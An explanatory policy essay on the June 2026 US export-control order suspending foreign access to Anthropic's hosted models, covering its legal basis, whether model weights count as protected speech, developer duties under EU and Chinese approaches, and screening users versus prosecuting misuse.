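In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

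The letter did not explain the threat in detail. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that a US company had told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

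On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Within two weeks, the government had switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by employer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

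The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill to extend the controls to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

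*Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a hosted model with older rules on software. Users send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights. The department could still argue that people can train a rival model on enough of those answers. But the deemed-export rules exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. Giving someone unpublished weights, by contrast, probably does count as releasing technology.

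The order took effect within hours because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The same order about a published model would have left every existing copy working. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 is also Chinese and outside the department's direct reach.

### Are model weights speech?

A government that cannot control published weights might require a licence to publish them. In the United States, this would raise a free-speech objection under the First Amendment. Courts there are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning a rule that blocks speech before it occurs.

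An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression. If courts agreed, a restriction on them would have to pass the courts' most demanding test. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

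Rozenshtein's reply is persuasive about the file itself, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks, but it may not settle whether the government can require a licence to publish it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

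Film censorship law offers an example of such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, prove their case and allow prompt court review. The June order had no similar protections. The government sent a confidential letter without warning, and access ended the same day.

Quick decisions and a right of appeal would matter a great deal if officials had to decide who counts as a genuine researcher. An official with no deadline could leave a critic's application unanswered for months. These protections would limit that kind of abuse, but they would not make it easier to find out what an applicant intends.

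### Rules for developers in Europe and China

Lawmakers can avoid judging users by placing duties on developers. According to Xu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires transparency and supply-chain documentation from the companies that provide and deploy general-purpose and high-risk AI. The Act's research exemption covers only models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a developer that publishes a general-purpose model does not qualify just because some of the people who download it are scientists.

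In the American debate, an article in Tech Policy Press supports the same approach. It opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A developer could meet this duty by filtering its training data or delaying a release, without knowing anything about who will use the model.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government has not settled how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping listed both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable among his priorities. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to block.

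Webster suggests that Chinese officials may feel safe partly because people in China must pass several layers of identity checks to get online and to use the platforms that reach large audiences. The state could therefore probably trace someone who used an open model to organise against it, even if the model ran on a private machine. Those checks do not cover people who download the same Chinese model in other countries, so they protect foreign governments much less. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could still lead officials to favour control.

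### Judging the person or the act

Gated access and export controls screen people before they have done anything, so they have to rely on facts such as employer or nationality, which are only loosely related to intent. Criminal law applies only after someone has acted. In the earlier screening example, relying on criminal law instead would let the 4,999 legitimate applicants whom the check refused get the file, but all 20 malicious applicants would get it too.

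Police can sometimes act before an attack, because attempts and conspiracies are crimes too. Some laws also cover possession. A US statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 175, makes it a crime to have a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that genuine research or another peaceful purpose would not reasonably justify. A court applying this law separates virologists from terrorists by comparing the agents a person has with the work they claim to be doing, much as US prosecutors judge good-faith hacking research by how the researcher behaved. A court can't make a similar comparison for possession of a model's weights, because everyone who downloads the model has an identical file.

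The threat of prison works best on people who expect to serve the sentence if caught. A scammer may weigh that risk against the money, but someone who plans to die in an attack will not, and a hacker working for a hostile government may never face a court. Investigators also have less evidence when a suspect ran the model privately, although crimes usually leave other evidence, such as purchases, messages and victims.

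Society can survive the first offences in fraud and most kinds of hacking while the police catch up. A conviction after a pandemic would come far too late, so the case for acting beforehand is strongest for pathogens. Someone who wants to build one still needs materials, and a DNA company can examine individual suspicious orders, which doesn't require judging everyone who downloads a model.
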